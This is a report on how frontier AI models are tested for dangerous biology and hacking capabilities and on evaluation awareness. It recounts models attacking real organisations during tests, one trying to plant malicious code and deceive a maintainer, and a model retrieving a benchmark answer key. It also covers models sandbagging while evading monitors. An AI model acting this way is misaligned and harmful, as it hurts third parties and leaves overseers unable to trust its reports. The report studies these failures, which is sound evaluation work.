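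The results give mixed support to the most popular explanation, a lack of physical skill. Biologists speak of "tacit knowledge", the know-how that people pick up through practice and find hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells look healthy. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see the techniques. But if a lack of hand skills had been the main obstacle, AI should have helped most with desk work and least with bench work, and the results were nearly the reverse. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, which requires careful handling, and not at all with completing the DNA task, which begins with reading sequences and choosing the right pieces.

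Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined that task using participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In the original data, 56 people with AI appeared to have chosen the right pieces of DNA, but many of them had ordered both right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, only 33 people used the right pieces, and only 29 of those also used a method that could have worked. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage was 41% of those 29, rather than the 21% of 56 that had made hand skills look like the bottleneck.

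Many of the failures thus began with a bad plan, often after the models had given incorrect advice. The 41% may overstate what an average novice could do with a good plan, because people who found the right pieces despite bad advice were probably more careful than average. Seventeen of the 29 failed even with a workable plan, so hand skills still mattered. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and warns that biosecurity professionals may rely too heavily on people's inexperience. The trial supports that warning, but it doesn't show that the barrier is a myth.

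Poor use of the models also reduced the benefit. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, so some people must have overruled good answers or asked poor questions. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong. But people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, which is hard to interpret because people who were struggling may have asked for more help. Novices used the models poorly in both studies and still gained a great deal in one of them, so poor use can't be the main reason the results differed.

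The nature of the tasks probably explains more. On a question set, a participant can earn a point by submitting one good answer from the model. In the laboratory, a novice needs a series of good answers, each suited to what has happened so far, and may take days to find out that one was wrong. People with AI made their first request for DNA materials sooner than the control group, but were no quicker to request the right ones. The models made it easier to start, but novices still could not tell that they had started badly. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the two studies, that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

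Predictions about the effect of better models depend on why the novices failed. Better models might change little if the main cause was a lack of manual skill, but could help a great deal if it was misleading advice from the models. In that case, that part of the barrier could disappear within one or two model generations.

### What forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues explain in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the group consisted of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median prediction was that 12% of the control group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

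The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%. These differences are uncertain because the groups were small, but they give evaluators reason to be cautious about asking specialists how hard a task would be for a beginner, since specialists may have forgotten what made it difficult.

The forecasters also estimated the chance that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered a second survey after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

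This was a modest change for people who had just overestimated the AI group's success rate by a factor of five, but it may have been reasonable. The trial covered one kind of attacker and one part of the work, and it couldn't rule out a doubling. The chance of an outbreak also depends on how many people want to cause one, whether they can obtain materials, and accidents unrelated to AI. The forecasters did think the trial was relevant. Their median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a repeat found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without.

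### Trials with newer models

Active Site plans to repeat the trial, but as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. There is only indirect evidence of how those models would perform in one.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly worded questions much better. As a rough calculation, if all 60 people in the AI group who requested materials for the DNA task had worked from a sound plan and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes, or 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the control group. This is probably too optimistic about the average novice's hand skills, but corrected advice alone might have turned the AI group's slight disadvantage on that task into a substantial uplift.

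Current models are still far from reliable at such planning. According to *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of designing and planning DNA assembly, GPT-6 Astra passed only 27% of the tasks that required a full protocol. With ten attempts at each task, it solved 36 of the 50. An expert might pick out the one good protocol from ten, but a novice often couldn't. These tasks may also be harder than the trial's task, which the team had simplified, so the low score doesn't contradict the finding that newer models avoid the old mistakes.

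Automation might reduce the need for hand skills too. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and run them on machines. People still built the laboratory, prepared the materials and dealt with several breakdowns, and nobody measured whether a novice could use it for anything dangerous. But if such facilities become common, trials done entirely by hand will understate what people can achieve.

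After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters expected little change, with a median forecast for the AI group of 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Their predictions before the trial had been much too high, and they may have overcorrected. The new forecasts could be too low because many forecasters have underestimated how fast models improve on benchmarks, and because this group made its second set of predictions before the reanalysis of the models' mistakes.

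### Cost and timing

A trial like this takes far longer than a developer usually has between finishing a model and releasing it. Preparing and running this one took four people more than a year. One of its senior authors reports, in a list of lessons that METR published, that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The last session was in August 2025, and by the time the paper appeared in February 2026, developers had replaced most of the models used in the trial.

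Finding people who can run a large trial well was harder than finding the money. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for creating the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. Much of the trial's cost is fixed, so testing an extra model with participants who are already there is fairly cheap. Developers can reuse a question set on every new model, but that advantage doesn't last long if models outscore the experts within months.

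METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the faster tests that developers run on each model in between. If a trial showed that novices using a model with a certain benchmark score succeed no more often than novices without the model, developers could have more confidence in that score for the next few months. If evidence is needed continuously, researchers could keep recruiting participants as new models appear.

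This works only if a developer can still tighten a model's safeguards after a late result, which rules out models with published weights. A six-month gap is also long by current standards. The reanalysis suggests that in about a year, models went from misleading novices on a crucial step to advising them correctly, so a trial that begins just before such a change could be out of date when it ends. That is why METR wants companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed.

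### Whether the trials studied the right people

Some critics of the Active Site trial think novices are the wrong people to study. Experts know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, so they should benefit from a capable model before novices do. By the time a trial with novices shows a clear effect, models may have been helping better-trained people for a year or more. Two past cases give some support to this concern. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in biology and chemistry. Investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States to a senior biodefence researcher.

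The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. If one person in a million would carry out a mass attack given the ability, there would be 300 such people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology doctorates. An expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed for the two groups to pose the same risk, which is quite possible if novices almost never succeed. The calculation assumes that people choose their training without regard to their intentions. It also leaves out people with a degree or a few years of experience, who are much more numerous than experts and need much less help than novices.

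Evidence on uplift for experts comes mainly from planning exercises. In a 2024 OpenAI trial with GPT-4, experts' accuracy improved by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' by 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. In a 2026 Anthropic exercise with 33 participants, biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 with Claude Mythos Preview and 0.37 with only the internet, but no plan was fully workable. These results are consistent with experts gaining at least as much as novices. Like other written tests, however, these exercises are limited because nobody had to carry out the plans.

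Laboratory trials with experts would be harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and they vary so much that two small groups could be badly matched. One solution is to have each expert do two similar tasks in random order, one with AI and one without, and compare that person's two results. Researchers would then have to make sure that the tasks were equally hard and that people didn't carry over what they learned in the first task to the second. Success is also difficult to define when the threat is a new design rather than a known procedure. For CB-2, developers still depend mostly on the judgement of expert panels.

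Even for novices, the trial was easier than real misuse in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a working laboratory, all the materials they needed and models without safety filters, and they never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. An attacker would have to arrange all of this, probably in secret. But participants could work only during sessions and only for eight weeks, and most were there for the hourly pay and a bonus, not out of strong commitment to the goal. A committed attacker could take a year, learn to use the models properly and pay someone for help.

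Conditions that change success rates in both groups don't necessarily change uplift, unless they affect one group more than the other. Blocking contact with other people probably made the control group do worse than it would have in real life, where a novice can ask questions on a forum, so the trial could have overstated what AI adds. Supplying the laboratory and materials could have had the opposite effect, since a model might be especially useful for setting up a laboratory and buying materials. METR concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real effect, and recommends that future trials investigate this.

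Despite these limits, the Active Site trial provided information that no question set could. It measured how often novices succeed without AI, which experts had disagreed about and mostly overestimated. It also showed that a model could outscore most virologists on written questions while still leading beginners to the wrong materials. The trial is strong evidence against a large effect of mid-2025 models on novices' success, but only weak evidence against a modest one. For late-2026 models, it is useful mainly as a baseline for comparison with the next trial.

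## What hacking tests settle and what they leave open

In hacking, unlike in biology, testers can often have the model try the dangerous task itself without harming anyone. They can install a widely used browser or operating system on an isolated computer and tell the model to break into it. If the model succeeds, the test has directly demonstrated the capability.

A computer can also check the result of a hacking test. A model that finds a flaw in a program still has to turn it into an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test set called ExploitGym, in which the model scores only if its exploit retrieves a secret string from the target computer.

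Automatic checks are less reliable at showing how the model succeeded. ExploitGym uses a second AI model to judge whether the exploit used the intended flaw or a shortcut. OpenAI found that the public marking software for another test set, SEC-bench Pro, could not accurately identify which flaw a model had hit. This limited the scores models could reach. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability.

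A simulated company network is still partly a proxy for a real one. Its software may be real, but it has no employees at work and usually no defenders. Breaking into a copy of a real browser is therefore more direct evidence of hacking ability than breaking into a simulated company network.

### Live defenders, stealth and cost

A success proves that a model can do at least that much, but Barnett and Thiergart note that it is unclear how far the ability carries over to other settings. AISI has tried to reduce this uncertainty with increasingly difficult simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. But the journalist Quinn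 reported that AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find, so, as with a real network, a solution was not guaranteed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the range in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never solved it.

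GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. If *q* is its true success rate on this network, the chance of 12 successes in a row is *q*¹². Setting that equal to 5% gives a 95% lower bound:

q = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 78%

The bound applies only to Zero Energy. Twelve successes against one network are weak evidence about how many other networks the model could break into.

The conditions also favoured the model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three advantages: the testers had switched off its safeguards, no security team was watching, and a set-up error gave it a head start.

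The lack of defenders matters most in long attacks. The Last Ones has 32 steps, according to a comment on dgavey's forum post *Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The comment also quotes AISI as saying it recorded the security alerts a model triggered but did not count them against the model's score. Suppose a security team had a 10% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each step. A model that otherwise never failed would complete all 32 steps about 3% of the time (0.9³²).

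Stealth seems to be a relative weakness of current models. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, the testing company Irregular gave it a set of short exercises. Its average success rate was 100% each for finding and exploiting flaws and for simulated network attacks, but only 52% for evading detection.

However, a low success rate may not deter an attacker if attempts are cheap. According to Thesis9, the fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. If every attempt cost $50, an attacker could try 1,000 companies for $50,000 and, with a 3% success rate, break into about 30 of them. A five-hour attack might also finish before a security team reacted. The lack of defenders in the test is therefore more reassuring for a company that an attacker has singled out than for companies in general. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*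 (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC responded to the result by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the gain over existing tools

Even a perfect demonstration can't show how much a model adds to the tools attackers already have. Measuring this requires a comparison, just as measuring uplift in biology requires a control group. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compared Claude Mythos Preview with earlier models, using the public evidence available in June. It treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills and reached a different conclusion about each.

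Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index of how well models exploit flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap slightly, so the size of the gap between the two models is uncertain, but Mythos Preview was clearly ahead of the trend.

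Epoch found two reasons why some people had mistakenly concluded that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equally capable. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Many of the older benchmarks were also nearly saturated, and only newer, harder ones showed the difference.

Epoch had no benchmark hard enough to test finding flaws, so it looked at how many flaws organisations reported. Anthropic had given selected organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws reported was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

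The May figure is about 3.6 times the baseline. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organisations were probably also searching much harder. If the number of flaws found is proportional to spending, a 3.6-fold increase in spending would explain the whole rise without any improvement in the model.

Epoch also found evidence that earlier models were already good at this work. The startup AISLE said some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. That evidence is limited, because it may be much easier to recognise a flaw in a selected piece of code than to find it in a large program.

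The curl project is a better test. People had already audited this widely used code library heavily, reportedly with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in it and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found problems to "any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. But most software has had far less scrutiny than curl, so a new model may find more elsewhere.

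Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, thought Mythos Preview was as good as elite security researchers, although it did not find entirely new classes of flaw. This is compatible with Epoch's conclusion, because Mythos Preview could be excellent at finding flaws and still be only a modest improvement on earlier models that were already very good. Its clearest advantages were that it judged the severity of flaws better and produced fewer false alarms, which saves the people who check its reports a lot of time.

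Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from a lack of study. Researchers could give an older and a newer model the same unaudited programs and the same budget, then count the real flaws each one finds. This wouldn't require anything dangerous, though the researchers would need to report the flaws privately so the maintainers could fix them.

### How OpenAI reached its verdict on Astra

OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking depends on what a model can do, not on how much it adds to existing tools, so a direct demonstration can do much more to settle whether a model has reached it. In short, a Critical model can attack hardened systems (those with extra protections) without step-by-step human help.

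On the evening of August 6, 2026, after a few days of evaluations and some expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It announced this the next day without publishing any scores, and it described the evaluations as preliminary. It had rated its previous models no higher than High.

OpenAI suspected that memorised answers had inflated Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on this set than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

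The most important evidence came from tests on real, widely used software. In May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that practical results still depended on how well people directed the models and checked their work. OpenAI removed most of that help, so its experts supervised the tests for safety and validated the results but could not give Astra ideas or influence its approach. Astra had the targets' source code, web access, common research tools and up to 64 helper agents.

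After 29 hours, Astra had built an attack that took control of a computer through its browser. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra found several previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and gained full control of it within 12 hours.

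On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later, together with the system card, which also gives these results:

| Test | Task | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench (best of four attempts) | Work out how a program functions without its source code | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break into software similar to some of OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
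| FrontierCyber, run by Irregular | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| FrontierCyber's "Elite" challenges | The same task at the highest difficulty | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| CyScenarioBench, run by Irregular | Complete a long attack at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

A computer could verify each of these successes, but people had to decide whether together they met the Critical threshold. The threshold requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's experts reported success against one browser and one operating system. In Irregular's tests, Astra also successfully attacked browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no success against a fully hardened target. OpenAI had to judge how far its two strongest results would apply to other systems, and which of Irregular's targets were hardened enough to count toward the threshold.

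Testing time may partly explain the difference between the two sets of results. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours for a whole round of testing, in which it runs thousands of simulations. Astra needed 41 hours for the official browser alone. The targets and tools also differed, so more time might not have changed Irregular's result.

The 25 days of extra testing made up for a lack of study, but they settled the question only because Astra succeeded. If the experts had stopped the browser test after 24 hours, they would have recorded a failure, even though Astra first succeeded five hours later. A few weeks of study can show that a model has a hacking capability, but may not be enough to show that it lacks one.

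### Tests that reached real systems

To measure what a determined attacker could do, evaluators often switch off a model's safety filters and give it an attacker's tools, including internet access. This also makes the test more dangerous. In the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, OpenAI left out the filters it uses in its products because it wanted to measure maximum capability, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

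AISI had a similar problem that month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted two cyber ranges, with filters off and internet access deliberately left on. In 10 of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and deceive its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

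WDEZ reported that Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30 and attributed them to a misconfigured test environment at another company. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the mistake behind a case that one of its customers disclosed that day. Irregular had invented a company name for a simulated attack without realising that it matched a real web address. The models had internet access, and in a handful of runs they attacked the real site and gained access to a production database.

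These incidents vary in how much they show about real-world ability. Irregular thinks its case shows little, because the site lacked several common protections and most leading models could exploit it easily. The Hugging Face break-in is stronger evidence, since the target was an AI company's own systems. At AISI, the most serious attempts failed, partly because people were paying attention, and a simulated network without defenders could not have tested the effect of that attention. But AISI thought several attempts came close to succeeding, so the failures are not good evidence that the models lack the ability.

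We also can't infer from the incidents how often models would behave this way elsewhere. At AISI, nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (about 21%) included such actions, while Irregular puts its rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. AISI's runs were unusual because some had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible by the intended route. They were also not fully independent, since one agent left accounts and materials online that later agents found and used. AISI is unsure when the models understood that their actions were real.

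### The cost of isolation

Evaluators responded by pausing some tests and isolating others more strictly. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused outside hacking evaluations of its unreleased models and, for a shorter time, its own hacking evaluations. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations, then announced on October 1 in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most evaluation work could resume with live monitoring, redesigned tests and tighter controls on internet access. AISI's evaluators must now justify internet access, which used to be allowed by default.

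The pause covered the weeks in which OpenAI judged Astra to be Critical and released it, when evidence from a government tester's hardest evaluations would have been especially useful. AISI published its Zero Energy results for the model on December 1, almost three months after the release.

Stricter isolation can also make a model look less capable than it is. Attackers use the internet to download tools and look things up, and Irregular warns that without it "threat scenarios lose fidelity". A model may fail offline only because it lacks software that any attacker could download. Irregular tested Astra without public internet access, while OpenAI's experts gave it web access. This difference is another possible reason why only OpenAI saw Astra defeat hardened targets. Irregular gives no figure for how much isolation lowers scores.

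Isolating the model from the internet makes some tests more accurate. A model with internet access may find the answer online or, as happened at Hugging Face, break into another system to get it. The current version of ExploitGym keeps models offline partly to prevent such cheating, so a success is better evidence that the model can do the task itself.

Isolated tests can also examine whether a model tends to attack systems it should leave alone, but their results depend heavily on the scenario. OpenAI set up decoy systems around the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether models would attack them instead of doing the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to access the decoys in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But AISI reported in September that, in simulations, Astra attacked the software supply chain (code that other programs rely on) without authorisation more often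 than earlier OpenAI models had. Both results may be correct, because Astra had different opportunities to misbehave in the two sets of tests.

Evaluators could measure how much isolation lowers a model's scores by giving it the same harmless tasks with and without internet access. If it scored much lower offline, they could add local copies of the tools and documents it had used online and test it again. Until they have done this, they should trust failures in isolated tests less than successes, since a model that fails offline might succeed with internet access.

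## Models that recognise a test or hold back

GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about hands-on laboratory work, well below the 80% that its developer, OpenAI, uses as a warning level. But the model declined to fully answer about a quarter of the questions. When OpenAI counted those as correct, the score rose to 90%. These percentages correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers, so excluding the refusals gives a score of about 86%. Both adjusted scores are above the warning level. An evaluator who looked only at the unadjusted score would have wrongly concluded that the model was below it.

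Refusal is one of five things that can lower a score:

| Cause | What happens | How testers can check |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model can't do the task | See whether it also fails harmless tasks that need the same skills |
| Refusal | The model declines or gives a deliberately limited answer | Read the answers and test a helpful-only version |
| Chance | The model fails this time but might succeed on another attempt | Repeat the task |
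| Recognition of a test | The model responds differently because the task looks like a test | Present the same task in a more realistic setting |
| Deliberate underperformance | The model gives a worse answer than it could, without saying so | Compare related tasks, train the model further or examine its internal activity |

Researchers use "evaluation awareness" to mean a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. The term does not imply anything about consciousness. "Sandbagging" means deliberate underperformance. To sandbag only on dangerous-capability tests, a model has to recognise them, but it can recognise a test and still do its best.

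Recognising a test can even raise a model's score. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case that Anthropic reported in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 guessed from the form of some web-research questions that they came from a benchmark, then identified the benchmark, found the answer key and used it. Anthropic later disallowed three more answers that the model had obtained in unintended ways, which lowered its score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Recognition is therefore a reason to check a result, but it doesn't show whether the score is too high, too low or correct.

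### Errors that depend on a test's purpose

Evaluators normally assume that their errors have nothing to do with what a test is for. A clumsy prompt or a small token budget should lower scores on harmless and dangerous tasks alike, so evaluators can find such problems on harmless tasks and correct them everywhere. A model that underperforms only on dangerous-capability tests breaks this assumption. Its score on such a test is roughly:

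score = ability − *h* + random error

Here *h* is the amount the model holds back, which is zero on harmless tasks. More questions reduce the random error but leave *h* unchanged. Suppose a model could answer 84.8% of a set of questions but holds back and scores 68.9%. Increasing the number of questions from 400 to 10,000 cuts the 95% margin of error from about 4.5 points to about 0.9, but the score still understates the model's ability by about 16 points.

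Switching to another kind of test may not help either, because a model could recognise the purpose of question sets, agent tasks and red teaming alike. This problem also becomes more likely as models improve, since recognising tests and underperforming convincingly takes considerable ability, whereas a software bug affects weak and strong models equally.

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the "evaluation differential" as a model's average result in test-like settings minus its result on the same tasks in settings like ordinary use. They prove that this difference cannot be determined from an overall average. In their example, one model scores 1 in every test-like setting and 0 in ordinary use, while another scores one half everywhere. If half the settings are of each kind, both models average one half, so they can be distinguished only by comparing results between the two kinds of setting.

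A success in a test is still evidence of capability, whether or not the model recognised the test, but a claim that the model falls below a threshold is much less reliable. Suppose the threshold is 50% and the model scores 30% in tests. If it scores 25 points lower in tests than in ordinary use, its score in ordinary use would be 55%. Vishwarupe and colleagues add that some tasks exist only as tests, so there is no ordinary-use result to compare. This is true of the most dangerous tasks in biology.

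### How often models recognise tests

Most published rates measure how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. The table gives figures from OpenAI's report on Astra and, for Claude Opus 4.7, from Vishwarupe and colleagues. All the figures come from studies of behaviour, not of dangerous capabilities.

| Model | Setting | Share showing awareness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research's deception and sabotage tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |
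| GPT-6 Astra | The same tests, one effort setting lower | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | The same tests, at that lower setting | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated coding work inside OpenAI | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same simulated work | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One of Anthropic's alignment tests | About 9% |

The settings are too different to compare with each other, but within each one Astra mentions testing more often than the earlier OpenAI model. The trend at Anthropic is less clear. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 expressed suspicion of being tested about as often as previous models. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that two of Anthropic's measures gave conflicting results on whether the rate had risen for that model.

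Models may also recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic has a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that its output showed signs of recognition in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive behaviour, but in under 1% of real conversations. The coding figure is one of the few such figures from a capability test.

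*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examines whether six openly available models recognise tests without saying so. A simple statistical detector, called a probe, could distinguish benchmark prompts from real users' messages by the models' internal activity. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no verbal sign of awareness, and the probe's reading hardly predicted which answers would. Benchmark prompts differ from users' messages in style as well as purpose, so the probe may partly have detected style. Even so, a model's failure to mention a test is poor evidence that it rarely recognises one.

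Models also have a related habit of reasoning about how their work will be graded. This is usually less worrying for capability scores, because a model that is thinking about its grade is normally trying to raise it. Anthropic found this reasoning in most of Mythos 5.1's long coding tasks at the start of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results.

### Whether recognition changes the results

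Recognising a test sometimes changes how a model acts on behaviour tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an independent group that tests models for deception. When the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about being tested, it acted covertly more often, and when they introduced such reasoning, it did so less often. Anthropic ran a similar experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 by damping the internal activity associated with awareness of being tested. According to the result Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, this modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse, and had "limited effects on other evaluations".

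Evaluators have discarded or discounted results because models recognised the tests. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had so often recognised them as tests (Willison, 2025). Heidari and colleagues cite an outside evaluator that declined to give any verdict on a frontier model's alignment. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, but it did not treat such low rates as substantial evidence because the model so often showed awareness of being tested and the testing period was so short.

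OpenAI's results on simulated coding work are more encouraging. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, and 57% fewer when OpenAI left out every task in which either model mentioned a test. Test awareness that the models expressed therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though awareness they didn't express still could.

These findings don't carry over directly to capability tests. A model that recognises an honesty test can pass by behaving honestly during the test. A model that recognises a hacking test still needs the skill to break in, and recognising the test would make its score understate its ability only if it failed on purpose. None of the experiments above varied models' awareness of being tested and measured the effect on dangerous-capability scores. Developers could do this with existing methods, so this part of the uncertainty comes from a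 lack of study.

### Holding back when told to

OpenAI told Astra to underperform on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on dangerous subjects, and the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell by the same amount. OpenAI then had another AI model check both models' reasoning for signs of sandbagging on the answers that had changed from right to wrong.

When OpenAI also told the two models to avoid detection, the monitor still caught nearly 100% of Sol's cases but less than 11% of Astra's, and none of Astra's on a set of software-engineering tasks. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) summarises work by Li and colleagues in which earlier frontier models escaped such monitors 16–36% of the time. The comparison is rough because the tests and monitors were different.

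OpenAI also tried the first layer of the monitoring system it uses in practice, which checks a model's actions as well as its reasoning. This layer caught almost no sandbagging on WMDP by either model, even when OpenAI had not told the models to hide it. On the software tasks, it caught under half of Astra's cases without an instruction to hide the sandbagging and 2.1% with one. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to underperform covertly.

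A monitor that sees a model's actions can be much better at catching other kinds of misbehaviour than at catching a model that holds back on a test. When OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system, a monitor with full access caught every successful attack because the attack was visible. A wrong answer on a test, however, looks the same whether the model was mistaken or holding back.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors could not reliably distinguish normal models from ones that other researchers had trained to underperform.

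These results concern ability, since people had told or trained the models to hold back. In the WMDP test, Astra did not hide its sandbagging when OpenAI only mentioned the monitor. In the decoy test, a similar mention made its attacks harder to detect from its reasoning alone, so its concealment doesn't always require an instruction.

### Holding back without being told

Anthropic looked for unprompted sandbagging by Mythos 5.1 in 800 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests, 500 from biology and 300 from hacking. A grader model rated each for signs of sandbagging, and none scored above 1 out of 10. Automated monitoring of the model's use inside Anthropic also found no cases.

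The strength of this evidence against sandbagging depends on what share of cases the grader could detect. If it could detect 11%, the upper limit for OpenAI's monitor when Astra was hiding its sandbagging on WMDP, it should have flagged about 88 transcripts had Mythos 5.1 held back in all of them. A clean result would then be strong evidence against sandbagging on that scale. At the same detection rate, if the model had held back in only 2% of transcripts, the chance of no flags would be about 17%. If the grader was as weak as OpenAI's practical monitor was on WMDP, the audit provides very little evidence.

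The choice of grader matters too. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that the evaluators in an earlier Anthropic assessment came largely from the tested model's family, so agreement among them might reflect shared assumptions. Anthropic could measure its grader's detection rate by adding transcripts from a model it had told to hold back.

AISI tested Astra for sabotage, a related behaviour, by asking it to help with AI safety research in a simulated company. AISI found no sabotage in this behaviour test, but warned that the model might act differently outside a simulation.

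A model could also underperform by accident. Taylor and colleagues point out that training meant to remove refusals may remove only the explicit ones, leaving a model that gives worse answers instead of openly refusing. A helpful-only model could then score below its true ability without any intent to deceive.

### Checks on a low score

The most direct check is to vary the apparent purpose of a test while keeping the task the same. *Propensities Please* (2026) does this with models instructed to hold back, asking them harmless questions with and without a note that presents the questions as part of a dangerous-capability evaluation. With 400 questions, the margin of error on the difference is at most about 6 points, so a drop of 16 points, like Astra's on WMDP, would be obvious, but a drop of 3 points could be due to chance.

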